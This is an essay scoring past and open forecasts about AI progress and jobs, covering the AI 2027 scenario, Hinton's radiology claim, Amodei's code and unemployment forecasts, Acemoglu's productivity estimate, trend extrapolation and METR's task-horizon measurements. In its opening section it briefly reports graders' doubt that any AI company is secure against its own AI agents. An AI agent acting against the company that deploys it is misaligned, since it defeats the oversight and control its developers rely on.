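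In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the pace its scenario predicted. At that rate, the 16 months since publication had produced roughly 11 to 14 months of the predicted progress, a lag of two to five months. The section for early 2026, on the automation of coding, had held up well, but the section for mid-2026, in which China's government merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority, had not. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would by then be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but the graders doubt that any company is secure even against its own AI agents.

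The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because the second left out older predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. The first grade would have risen from about 65 per cent to 75 per cent or more if the graders had treated each prediction separately instead of averaging by category. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, and self-grading worked in his favour.

Outside checks of the *AI 2027* scenario have been fairly favorable. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind. The other 22 were starting to show or not yet testable. Forecasters from FutureSearch had studied the scenario's models before publication and predicted slower progress. A year later, they called many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

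The most famous part of the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, remains ungraded. Its authors have wavered about it. By the end of 2025, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was that AI would replace a leading company's human programmers in late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median earlier, to mid-2028.

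### Where machines stand, and whether the direction of error changed

By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also settled famous open problems in mathematics, including Navier–Stokes. Machines still can't do everything people can, and the gap is widest in physical work. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected that a robot would first be able to wire a new house around 2040, and nothing so far shows that this was too pessimistic.

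Expert forecasts seem to have gone from too early to too late. The dates that experts named before 1980 passed without the predicted advances, whereas since about 2015 AI has reached many milestones sooner than experts predicted. Part of this reversal comes from which forecasts survive. The early record contains many bold predictions by individuals, which people enjoy quoting, while the recent record consists largely of polls. Respondents to the only early poll, in 1972, were far less optimistic than Minsky.

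The method of building AI also changed, which explains more of the forecasting errors. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they predict badly. In 1964 Burck called writing programs to solve particular problems "more productive (so far)" than imitating networks of neurons. Minsky and Simon expected such programs to go much further than they did. From about 2012 neural networks improved steadily as companies gave them more data and computing power, so AI became more a matter of steady work. Forecasters who judged by the slower decades before then expected advances later than they came.

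The scores fit this account. By 2025, when the faster trend was plain, the median forecasts for benchmarks were close, with some too high and others too low, though forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

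AI researchers may also have forecast too little progress because the failed predictions of the 1960s made them too cautious. Muehlhauser describes a 1984 panel where senior researchers urged colleagues to rein in expectations and coined the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow if they didn't. That caution may have lasted, but it can't be the main cause, because the superforecasters didn't share this professional history and gave AI even lower chances than the specialists did.

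The reversal has two exceptions. Forecasts that already assumed very fast progress, such as *AI 2027*, have still been somewhat too early, and so have forecasts about machines that must cope with the physical world. In 2016 Ford promised a fully driverless car for taxi fleets by 2021, and in 2022 it closed the company that was developing the technology. Muehlhauser often encountered the argument that we should expect today's forecasts to be too optimistic because AI researchers were too optimistic in the past. Applying that correction to the 2023 survey would have moved its date for solving a Millennium Prize problem beyond 2050, further from the truth.

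## Scoring forecasts of AI and jobs made since 2016

The best-known recent forecasts about work that have come due were made by Geoffrey Hinton in 2016, Andrew Yang in 2018 and Dario Amodei in March 2025, and all three expected change too soon. Correcting for the over-optimism of early AI researchers would have improved these forecasts, but it would have made forecasts about mathematics worse. Amodei's later warning about entry-level office jobs and Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a small productivity gain cannot be scored yet.

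### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Hinton, who later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that machines would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

Hinton's advice implied that hospitals would not need the people who were about to start training, which was false. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training posts, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average. That was 48 per cent more than in 2015, while prices rose by about 36 per cent. If American programmes had stopped taking trainees, the country would have had about 5,500 fewer radiologists by 2026 (five classes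 of about 1,100), or roughly one in seven.

The capability claim is harder to score. It was false at five years, when no system could read the usual range of scans better than radiologists. By the ten-year limit in November 2026, Hinton's claim was arguable for breast screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI selected the mammograms that needed two human readers. The clinics found 29 per cent more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Scoring the whole claim would require similar trials for other kinds of scans.

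Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he meant only image analysis, his advice to stop training radiologists did not follow. One study found that radiologists spend 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If a machine did all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 56 per cent more patients, and hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that.

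### Yang and the truck drivers

In February 2018 Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur running for US president, told *The New York Times* that self-driving vehicles would put "a million truck drivers out of work". The deadline, "in just a few years", is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is imprecise, and five years is a generous reading.

According to the government's survey of employers, there were 1.80 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2018 and 2.04 million in May 2023. Their number grew faster than total employment, and their median pay rose slightly faster than prices. The forecast was false, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

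Frey and Osborne had also expected trouble for drivers, giving heavy-truck driving a 79 per cent chance of being automatable. But driverless trucks, like Wiener's automatic factories, came later than forecast. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas only in 2025, with very few trucks. Yang's error is therefore no evidence of what will happen to drivers once such trucks are common.

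### Amodei on who writes the code

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much more precise forecast on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the same week that he expected 20 to 30 per cent.

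Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Researchers and companies have since measured the share in several ways:

- Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the Python programming language, and ran it on over 30 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub.
- DX, a company that sells data on programmers' productivity, asks developers at hundreds of firms what share of their code AI writes. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives the latest results.
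- He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that labels the pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that it attributes to AI.
- Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates the share of code merged at Anthropic, meaning code accepted into the company's shared codebase.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's own later figure.

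| Code counted | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US contributors on GitHub | December 2024 | About 30% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code at hundreds of companies, by developers' own estimate | End of 2025 | 22% | DX |
| The same | Early 2026 | 27.4% | DX |
| The same | April–June 2026 | 51.9% | DX |
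| Pull requests at one software company | April 2026 | About 90% | He and colleagues |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

The 90 per cent forecast was false at its deadline, both for the industry and on the most charitable reading, which covers only Anthropic. In an interview in autumn 2025, Amodei nevertheless called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the share would have been nearer 90 per cent if it included scripts that people run once and throw away, but few listeners would have counted those.

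Redwood Research reads the forecast as giving about a 65 per cent chance that the share would reach 90 per cent within six months. On that reading the Brier score is 0.42, worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have earned. The forecast for March 2026 can't be refuted because it uses the word "may". Without that word it would also be false, though it was true of some individuals. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that, as of January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool had written no code himself for more than two months. Such cases are weak evidence about the average.

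Still, Amodei was right about the direction and scale of the change. AI wrote a low-single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company released its coding tool in February 2025. Krishna's forecast had no deadline and looked accurate for about a year, until DX's figure nearly doubled in one quarter. Some of that jump may come from developers overstating their use of AI when they think employers reward it.

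In March 2025, Amodei also made a rarely quoted prediction that programmers would become more productive for as long as they had to specify designs and check security. He cited comparative advantage, as Simon had, but unlike Simon, he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

### More code, but how much more software?

AI can write most of the code without replacing most of the programmers, and two studies from 2026 measured the gap. One, by He and colleagues, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that set its engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change.

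A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with heavier use, reaching 1.5 times the old level under the strictest controls. Output per head across the company had nearly doubled by April 2026, the tenth month. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

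The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, which makes the result closer to an upper bound than an average. And pull request counts become less reliable once managers make them a target.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to finished software. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced:

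- 17.3 times as many lines of code;
- 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes);
- 2.5 times as many pull requests;
- 1.3 times as many releases of finished software.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages of the work that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In the standard formula, if the two have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, 2.8 times as much code raises a stage's output by only 24 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by 26 per cent.

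In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, sharply in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study largely misses software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

These results weaken any forecast that infers how many programmers firms will need directly from the share of code AI writes. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

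### The forecasts still open

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. By July an interviewer was summarising the forecast to him without the time frame or the unemployment figure (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025).

Amodei made a third forecast that is still open in his Council on Foreign Relations talk. He expected that in two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", so this is one of the few forecasts here that can have a Brier score. At 75 per cent, the score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

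Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, published a much more modest estimate in 2024. He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years.

None of these forecasts came with a full test, so the thresholds below are one way to supply it while the outcomes are unknown.

| Forecast | Final deadline | Reading that would confirm it | Reading that would refute it |
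|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | A month at 10% or more in the US, with losses concentrated in office jobs exposed to AI | No such month |
| Half of entry-level office jobs gone | May 2030 | Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations at half its May 2025 level | A fall well short of half |
| AI does anything people do on a computer | March 2029 | AI matches professionals on months-long projects across remote occupations | Professionals still do better in some of them |
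| Productivity gain of at most 0.66% | End of 2034 | No visible rise in productivity growth, and no lead for industries that use AI most | Growth half a point a year above its earlier average, led by those industries |

In the first two forecasts, Amodei said only what "could" happen, so strictly speaking no outcome refutes them. It is still reasonable to hold him to them, because a warning is of little use if the event is very unlikely.

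### Unemployment since the warning

US unemployment was 4.2 per cent when Amodei gave his warning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for November 2025 was 4.6 per cent, according to *November Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025). The rate had fallen to 4.1 per cent by October 2026, according to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), and was 4.0 per cent in November.

Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million people over the year. If all of them had stayed and failed to find work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 per cent, given a labour force of about 170 million. That is still less than half the lower end of Amodei's forecast. Of the economists Rainey quotes on the November figures, Carl Weinberg thinks the economy is at or near full employment, while Heather Long sees a "low hire, low fire" market in which wages have fallen behind inflation.

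Amodei's forecast of May 2025 covered the next one to five years, so its window opened only in May 2026 and the low unemployment rate does not refute it. Reaching 10 per cent by May 2030 would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people. American unemployment has reached that level in three episodes since 1948, around 1982, 2009 and 2020. About 15 per cent of all 42-month periods since 1948 include a month at 10 per cent or more, which is a fair baseline for the time that remains. Recessions and a pandemic caused all three episodes and, as with Wiener's forecast, another slump of that kind should not count in Amodei's favour.

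### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence in Amodei's favour concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work language models could do.

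They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

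Firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated where people have AI do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

The pattern may have other causes, and critics have blamed the sharp rise in interest rates from 2022, which hit technology companies hard. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their August data support this, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the estimate.

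Differences in education are a more serious problem for their case. Without controls, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points, and also controlling for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have fared badly for some other reason, or AI may mainly replace what people learn at college. Exposed and unexposed jobs were also diverging during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and make no forecast.

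Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap is much smaller than the change Amodei described. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs are therefore at most about 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. If employment of young workers in exposed jobs kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 22 per cent below its 2022 level by May 2030, less than half the fall in the forecast.

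A Danish study found even less. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

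The Danish and American results are compatible. A loss concentrated among the youngest workers would barely change an average over all workers, and the Danish comparison of users with non-users cannot easily detect people whom firms never hired. The Danish data end in 2024, before coding agents spread. They are strong evidence that chatbots had not transformed the labour market by then, but weak evidence about how AI will affect jobs by 2030.

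### Acemoglu's small number

Acemoglu's estimate multiplies a few quantities:

1. AI can affect about 19.9 per cent of the work in the US economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the total.
3. On those tasks, AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs, which is about 14.4 per cent of all costs.
4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent.

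The second step looks the most vulnerable, because the 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, and language models have spread quickly. If firms automated all of the exposed work, the gain would be 2.9 per cent. If the saving on each task also doubled, it would be 5.7 per cent, still under 0.6 points a year. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade, so the two forecasts remain far apart even with generous inputs.

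The programmer studies give some support to the third step. Developers who released 1.3 times as much software needed about 23 per cent less labour for each release, close to the 27 per cent that Acemoglu assumed. Pull requests doubled at the company in He and colleagues' study, which would imply a labour saving of 50 per cent, but a pull request is only an intermediate product. AI is also furthest ahead in programming, so it may save less labour in other work.

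The method leaves out gains from new products and from scientific discoveries that people would not have made without AI. If AI raises growth mainly through such discoveries, the estimate could be far too low even if every input is correct.

Acemoglu's forecast will also be hard to confirm. It amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points of growth in total factor productivity a year. American growth on that measure slowed by about a full point a year between the decade around 2000 and the one after 2007, for reasons economists still dispute. By 2034 the data could show that the forecast was much too low, but a gain of 0.66 per cent would be indistinguishable from no gain.

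## Extrapolating a trend and judging when it will break

Acemoglu's estimate depends on assumptions about tasks, costs and the speed of adoption. Trend extrapolation needs none of these, because the forecaster extends a measured series at its past rate of change. For twelve groups of American occupations in the 1980s, this method had half the error of the official projections. But it would have missed the end, around 1970, of the long fall in American working hours. Researchers have since tested it on dozens of technologies, so a forecaster can know roughly how large an error to expect.

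### Choosing the series, the window and the curve

The series should measure what the forecast is about. Someone forecasting computer speed should extend a measure of speed, not the number of transistors on a chip, even though the two rose together for decades.

The window is the stretch of past data used to estimate the growth rate. A short window picks up noise. The 1964 committee took three years of productivity growth about 0.3 percentage points above the post-war trend as the start of a new era. If yearly growth typically strays 1.5 points from its average, a three-year average will typically stray by about 0.9 points, three times the excess that alarmed the committee. A long window averages out more noise but may include years when growth had different causes. A window that starts in a slump and ends in a boom exaggerates growth.

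The hardest choice in extrapolating a trend is which curve to fit. A straight line adds the same amount every year, and an exponential multiplies by the same factor. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, so the two are hard to distinguish from early data. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that doubles it every year. After three years an exponential has reached 8, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 7.9, and one with a ceiling of 100 has reached 7.5. A measurement error of 10 per cent would hide the difference. After ten years the three curves stand at 1,024, 506 and 91.

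### How far forecasts of technology have missed

The standard test of a forecasting method is hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past year with only the data available by then and comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws of progress this way, using the cost and production of 62 technologies. The two laws that matter most are Moore's law and Wright's law. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage every time total past production doubles.

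Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was "not far behind", according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and found that the two laws usually make errors of similar size and direction. This is unsurprising because production of a growing technology tends to rise exponentially, so years and past output give much the same information. Wright's law is also harder to use for a dated forecast, because the forecaster must first predict production.

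Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with known error bars and tested it on 53 technologies. They assumed that surprises are permanent, so if a cost falls unusually far one year, later costs continue from the new level instead of returning to the old trend line. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change. This method was more accurate than fitting a line through all the data, especially for short horizons.

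The errors then follow a simple formula. For the logarithm of cost, a forecast *t* years ahead from *m* years of data has a variance of roughly

*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*),

where *s* is the size of a typical yearly surprise. Each of the *t* future years adds its own surprise, with variance *s*², which gives *s*²*t*. The forecaster also has the average rate slightly wrong. An average over *m* years has a variance of *s*²/*m*, and extending it for *t* years multiplies the error by *t* and the variance by *t*², which gives *s*²*t*²/*m*.

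Suppose *s* is 0.1, so that costs typically stray about 10 per cent from the trend in a year, and both *t* and *m* are 10. The variance is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Its square root is 0.45, and raising *e* to that power gives a typical error factor of about 1.6. If the trend has a cost falling from 100 to 37 in ten years, the actual cost should be between 24 and 58 about two times in three. The table shows how the error factor grows with the horizon when *s* is 0.1.

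| Years ahead | From 10 years of data | From 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Real errors are somewhat larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond extended the formula to allow for that. They did not model sudden changes of trend, but their data contained some, so the errors they measured include the effects. They concluded that these breaks are not large or common enough to ruin the method.

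Solar panels show the value of extrapolating a trend. Their price fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, averaging a fall of about 10 per cent a year after 1980. Farmer and Lafond gave only a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the price kept falling by 10 per cent a year, it would reach about 14 cents by 2030, and Chinese export prices were already below that in 2024. Coal has cost about the same for 150 years after inflation, so the same method would have correctly forecast no improvement. Experts, by contrast, underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades.

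The record probably makes extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is, because people tend to keep long price series for technologies that succeeded. Even so, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who forecasts a break without giving a reason.

### How trends end

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959, and he extended the trend for ten more years. By his own later count, about nine of the ten doublings happened. In 1975 he lowered the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and doubling that every two years gives about 109 billion by 2022. Nvidia's leading AI chip that year had 80 billion, so the forecast was too high by a factor of only 1.4 after the count had grown 35 million times.

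Smaller transistors had also made chips faster, and people came to treat the two trends as one. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips rose 38-fold, from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. At that rate it would have reached 144 gigahertz by 2014, but in 2024 the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 gigahertz.

The gains in speed depended on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrank, which kept the heat per square centimetre steady. By about 2005 engineers could not lower the voltage much further without current leaking through the transistors, and faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Transistor counts kept rising, but a program that could use only one processor gained far less than before.

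Some people saw the break in chip speeds coming. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that if trends continued, chips would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor within a few years. The trend in speed depended on the trend in heat, which was heading for an impossible value. The best general method for judging when a trend will break is to extend the trends it depends on and check whether any reaches an impossible value, since a long run of past growth, however smooth, gives no such warning.

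### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The most influential trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can handle, based on how long they would take a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
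2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

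In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks, which changed many of the estimates. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

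Forecasts for 2026 depended heavily on the choice of window. The best model in METR's new estimates was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 5.3 hours. The table extends that horizon at each of the three rates.

| Window | Doubling time | Early February 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 45 hours |
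| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 122 hours |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, above all three forecasts, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, used the first result to grade a forecast made seven weeks earlier. Cotra had relied mainly on the trend since 2019 and given a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40. In March Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

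Forecasters who assumed that growth would speed up sharply in 2025 overestimated it. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, more than three times what GPT-5 reached. The *AI 2027* scenario included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached 4 hours at 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2025. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes at that level, and no model released in 2025 came close to 4 hours. An exponential fitted to recent years did better than either these accelerating curves, which were too fast, or the trend fitted to a longer window, which was too slow.

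By May 2026 METR was warning that its measure was unreliable above 16 hours, because it included too few tasks that the best models could not do. In November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, and the post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A data series can therefore end while the underlying progress continues.

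Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise. They did not dispute the exponential growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate of growth is therefore better established than the level. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR's most skilled people tended to attempt the hardest tasks, which would make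 those tasks look shorter than they are, and this possible bias remains untested.

### A trend that may be bending upwards

AI that speeds up AI research could make the trend steeper. The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who work on the *AI 2027* scenario, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace a leading company's human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down.

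According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a simple extension of the trend, in which the acceleration compounds, would bring superintelligence within a year. The mechanism is plausible, which makes this case stronger than the committee's in 1964, but it extrapolates from an even shorter window, an estimate for one company at one time. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret what they saw. The estimate is a good reason to give faster progress a substantial probability, but it does not yet establish a new growth rate that can be extended for a year.

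### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used trends to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* introduced the report to a wide readership. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using comparisons with biology. One of these "anchors" was the computation a human brain does, and another was all the computation that animal brains did during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average.
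2. Project the effective computation available for training each year. This depends on how much companies spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use it.
3. Find when the available amount reaches the required amount.

By 2022 Cotra had moved the median date from the early 2050s to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 reassessment by John Crox, who compared the projections with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became 3 times as efficient. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

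The larger anchors are roughly twelve powers of ten beyond the AI of 2020. Covering that distance takes 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and 12 years if it is 10.7 times a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, the date moved to 2030.

The error began with the choice of data. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which by 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match a leading program of 2012. Cotra lowered this rate of improvement, about 68 per cent a year, because the task seemed easier to improve on than human-level AI would be. Later research found instead that gains are slow on tasks where researchers have already found the easy improvements, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had written that this part of the model had received the least research.

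Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors in Cotra's report and expected a new method to make its calculation obsolete. AI has advanced faster than the report implied, but mostly through the growth in computation that Cotra had described. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, and named algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model overconfident because it used single values where it needed ranges. Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn were right. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of a date as early as many forecasters now expect. Their point applies to any forecast that multiplies several trends together.

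Astral Codex Ten finds it reassuring that Cotra's report needed so little correction. But the corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast, and so far it has matched only current opinion. The report can't get credit for it until the event happens.

### From a measure to the economy

Farmer and Lafond defend trend extrapolation, arguing that expert opinion suffers from herding and vested interests and is hard to check, while the likely size of a trend's errors is known in advance. They would use both methods. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the breakthroughs picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* did poorly, and suggests watching for components that improve rapidly for decades, as computer chips did. These arguments support forecasts of a technology's cost and performance much more than forecasts of how people will use it.

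Transistor counts doubled about eleven times between 1973 and 1995, a roughly 2,000-fold increase, while American productivity grew at half its post-war rate. *Technological knowledge progress* tested Moore's law, Wright's law and others on 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017. Laws that perform similarly for single technologies gave very different results for whole countries. One implied that technological knowledge doubles in 4.6 years, while Wright's law implied that slow learning delays the doubling by 18 years.

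AI shows a similar gap. METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everyone's job. The human times come from people new to the task, who work more slowly than an experienced employee. Most of the tasks involve software. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

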